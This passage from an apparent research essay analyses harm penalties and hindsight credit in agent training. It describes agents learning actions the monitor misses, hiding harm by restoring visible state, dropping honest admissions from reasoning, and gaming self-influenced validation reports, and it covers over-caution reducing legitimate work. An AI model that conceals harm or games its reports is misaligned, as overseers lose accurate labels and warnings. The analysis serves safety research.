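Training would move the agent towards the concealed action. Hindsight credit does not cause this bias, since a uniform penalty has the same bias on average. But if hindsight credit reduces noise as intended, the agent needs fewer episodes to learn to prefer the concealed action.

An adjustable multiplier, λ, would not correct for unlabelled harm, because it responds only to the labelled harm rate. With a limit of 5 per cent, λ begins to fall once the agent uses the concealed action more than 81 per cent of the time, because the labelled harm rate is then below the limit. At that point, one episode in five still ends in harm.

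Missed harm distorts the ratios only if the detection rate depends on the action. If the monitor misses half the harm after every action, the ratios stay the same and the penalty is half as strong. Low and colleagues report that TraCeS tolerates moderate to high label noise, but tolerance of random errors would not protect against concealment.

False alarms can be just as misleading when harm is rare. Suppose harm occurs in 1 of 1,000 episodes, and the monitor flags every harmful episode but also 1 per cent of harmless ones. About 91 per cent of the penalised episodes are then harmless. An action that doubles the risk of harm gets a ratio of 1.09, while a harmless action that doubles the chance of a false alarm gets 1.91.

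Shen's experiments include evidence that agents learn to exploit such gaps during training. In a software repair task, the reward depended on validation reports that the agent could influence. After training, the reported score was close to its maximum, but the agent did less repair work than before. The reward in this task was for success, but a harm label based on the agent's own reports would have the same weakness.

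The check also needs to cover the whole episode. Kang and colleagues test for hazards after every step, because an agent could trigger one and then restore the visible state before the end. A check of only the final state would miss that hazard.

A developer can correct for concealment by auditing a random sample of episodes more thoroughly. If the audit covers 5 per cent of episodes, the corrected label for an audited episode is

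monitor's label + (audit result − monitor's label)/0.05

and all other episodes keep the monitor's label. For the concealed action, the average is 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20, the true harm rate. The correction is noisy, because each missed harm found by the audit counts 20 times, and it works only if the audit itself is reliable.

### Penalties on reasoning text

The two actions in the last table could also be two ways of writing about the same deletion. The agent always deletes the folder, but half the time it first writes that it has not checked for a second copy. If the monitor reads the reasoning, it may detect the harm far more often after this admission. The admission then gets a ratio of 1.8 and silence gets 0.2. The penalty would teach the agent to stop writing the admission without stopping the deletions, and the developer would lose a useful warning.

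A label that depends only on what happened to the files gives both versions a ratio of 1. Shen's penalty depends on the record of actions and states, not on the reasoning. The experiments measured actions and completed work, so they don't show whether training made the agent's reasoning less open. The risk follows from the arithmetic, but these experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out.

Even with a good label, GRPO penalises the reasoning along with the commands. A developer could apply the harm term only to the commands, but the agent may then learn little, because the reasoning often determines the command. Penalising that reasoning is reasonable when the agent could have decided to check instead, but the label must not rate silence as safer than an honest admission.

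### Over-caution

An error in the hindsight ratio can discourage useful steps that have no effect on harm. Suppose the harm probability is 0.02 and a learned h gives the folder listing a ratio of 1.5 instead of 1. The listing then gets a false harm advantage of 0.02 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.01, which becomes −0.10 with λ = 10. If the listing raises the chance of success by 8 percentage points, its total advantage is −0.02, so training makes the listing less likely.

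An adjustable multiplier λ can make this worse. If h misses the real cause of harm, the harm rate stays above the limit and λ keeps rising, which also strengthens the false blame on the listing.

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SLCA-GRPO*, describe a similar error with task rewards. When correct tool calls lead to a wrong summary, ordinary GRPO can penalise the calls. Their method computes separate standardised scores for the calls and the summary, and trains each only on its own score. With a 7B model, it beat GRPO by 9.15 percentage points on τ²-Bench. A similar division would stop the penalty for a deletion from also falling on the closing message, but a harmless listing would still share the penalty, because it is also a tool call.

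Shen measured over-caution with a larger allowance, under which requests that had been violations became legitimate. The agent trained with the penalty used the extra permission in 93.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 100 per cent for the agent trained on the task reward alone and 68.8 per cent before training. It completed all possible work in 89.6 per cent of attempts, against 97.9 per cent for the agent trained without the penalty. The penalty therefore slightly reduced both the use of the extra permission and the completion of work, but it did not teach the agent to avoid the extra requests altogether.

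A penalty can also push harm further below the limit than the developer asked for. Girgis and colleagues limited two kinds of violation to 1 per cent each in a grid world. Combining the rewards before standardising them drove both rates close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. When they standardised the rewards separately, the rates moved towards the limit. A developer might welcome a lower rate for the loss of a backup, but should choose it deliberately rather than get it as a side effect of standardisation.

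The kind of training data matters too. Kang and colleagues found that demonstrations of refusal accounted for most of the gain in avoiding attacks, and that demonstrations of finishing the task safely preserved more task success at a similar level of safety. A penalty indicates only that an episode went wrong, so the agent may also need to see safe ways to finish the task.

### What a fair test would compare

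A test of hindsight credit should use the same label, starting model and task reward for every method, and vary only how the penalty is assigned to steps. It needs at least four comparisons.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Uniform penalty | Does uneven credit help at all? |
| Harm critic | Does hindsight do better than predicting harm directly? |
| Step judge | Does hindsight do better than a language model that reads the episode? |
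| Random redistribution | Does it matter which steps get the blame? |

In random redistribution, the trainer calculates an episode's hindsight credits and then shuffles them among the steps, which preserves the total and the sizes of the individual penalties. In the five-step example, the shares of −0.62 and −0.38 would go to random steps, so each step would get −0.20 on average, with more noise than under equal shares. If hindsight credit does no better than shuffled credit, its gains come from the scale of the update or another part of the method. Lin and colleagues' ablation compares learned credit only with uniform credit. HCAPO's tests don't settle this question either, and its clipping would make the real and shuffled credits hard to distinguish.

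The harm critic should be about the same size as h and train on the same episodes. *SafetyDrift* (2026) suggests that a model can predict harm from the steps so far. Its monitor for agent episodes detected 94.7 per cent of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance. A critic used for training also needs accurate probabilities, because the size of each penalty depends on them.

A step judge could resemble the monitor in *StepSafe* (2026), which learns when to let an agent continue, ask for clarification or stop the agent. Zhang recommends checking judges and critics against what happens when the agent continues from a step, or when someone changes the step. Without this check, a poorly calibrated judge could make hindsight credit look better than it is.

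Zhang also asks that all methods get the same number of episodes, harm labels and computing hours, because a hindsight method that branches from chosen turns runs more episodes than a uniform penalty does. Otherwise, extra harmful episodes alone could explain the improvement.

The comparison should report task success alongside the harm rate measured by audit, not by the training labels. One method may be more cautious than another, so each should be tuned to the same audited harm limit before comparing task success. The test should also include tasks where a usually risky action is permitted and safe, as with Shen's larger allowance, and record how often the agent refuses or asks unnecessarily.

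Detecting a small difference in harm rates takes many test episodes: about 4,700 per method to distinguish 1 per cent from 0.5 per cent four times out of five at the 5 per cent significance level. Shen's 48 attempts were enough to show the large drop in violations. The penalised agent committed no violations that left it better off than following the rules, but the true rate of such violations could still be as high as 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Each method also needs several training runs, because even thousands of test episodes from one trained model cannot show how much the result would vary if the developer trained it again.
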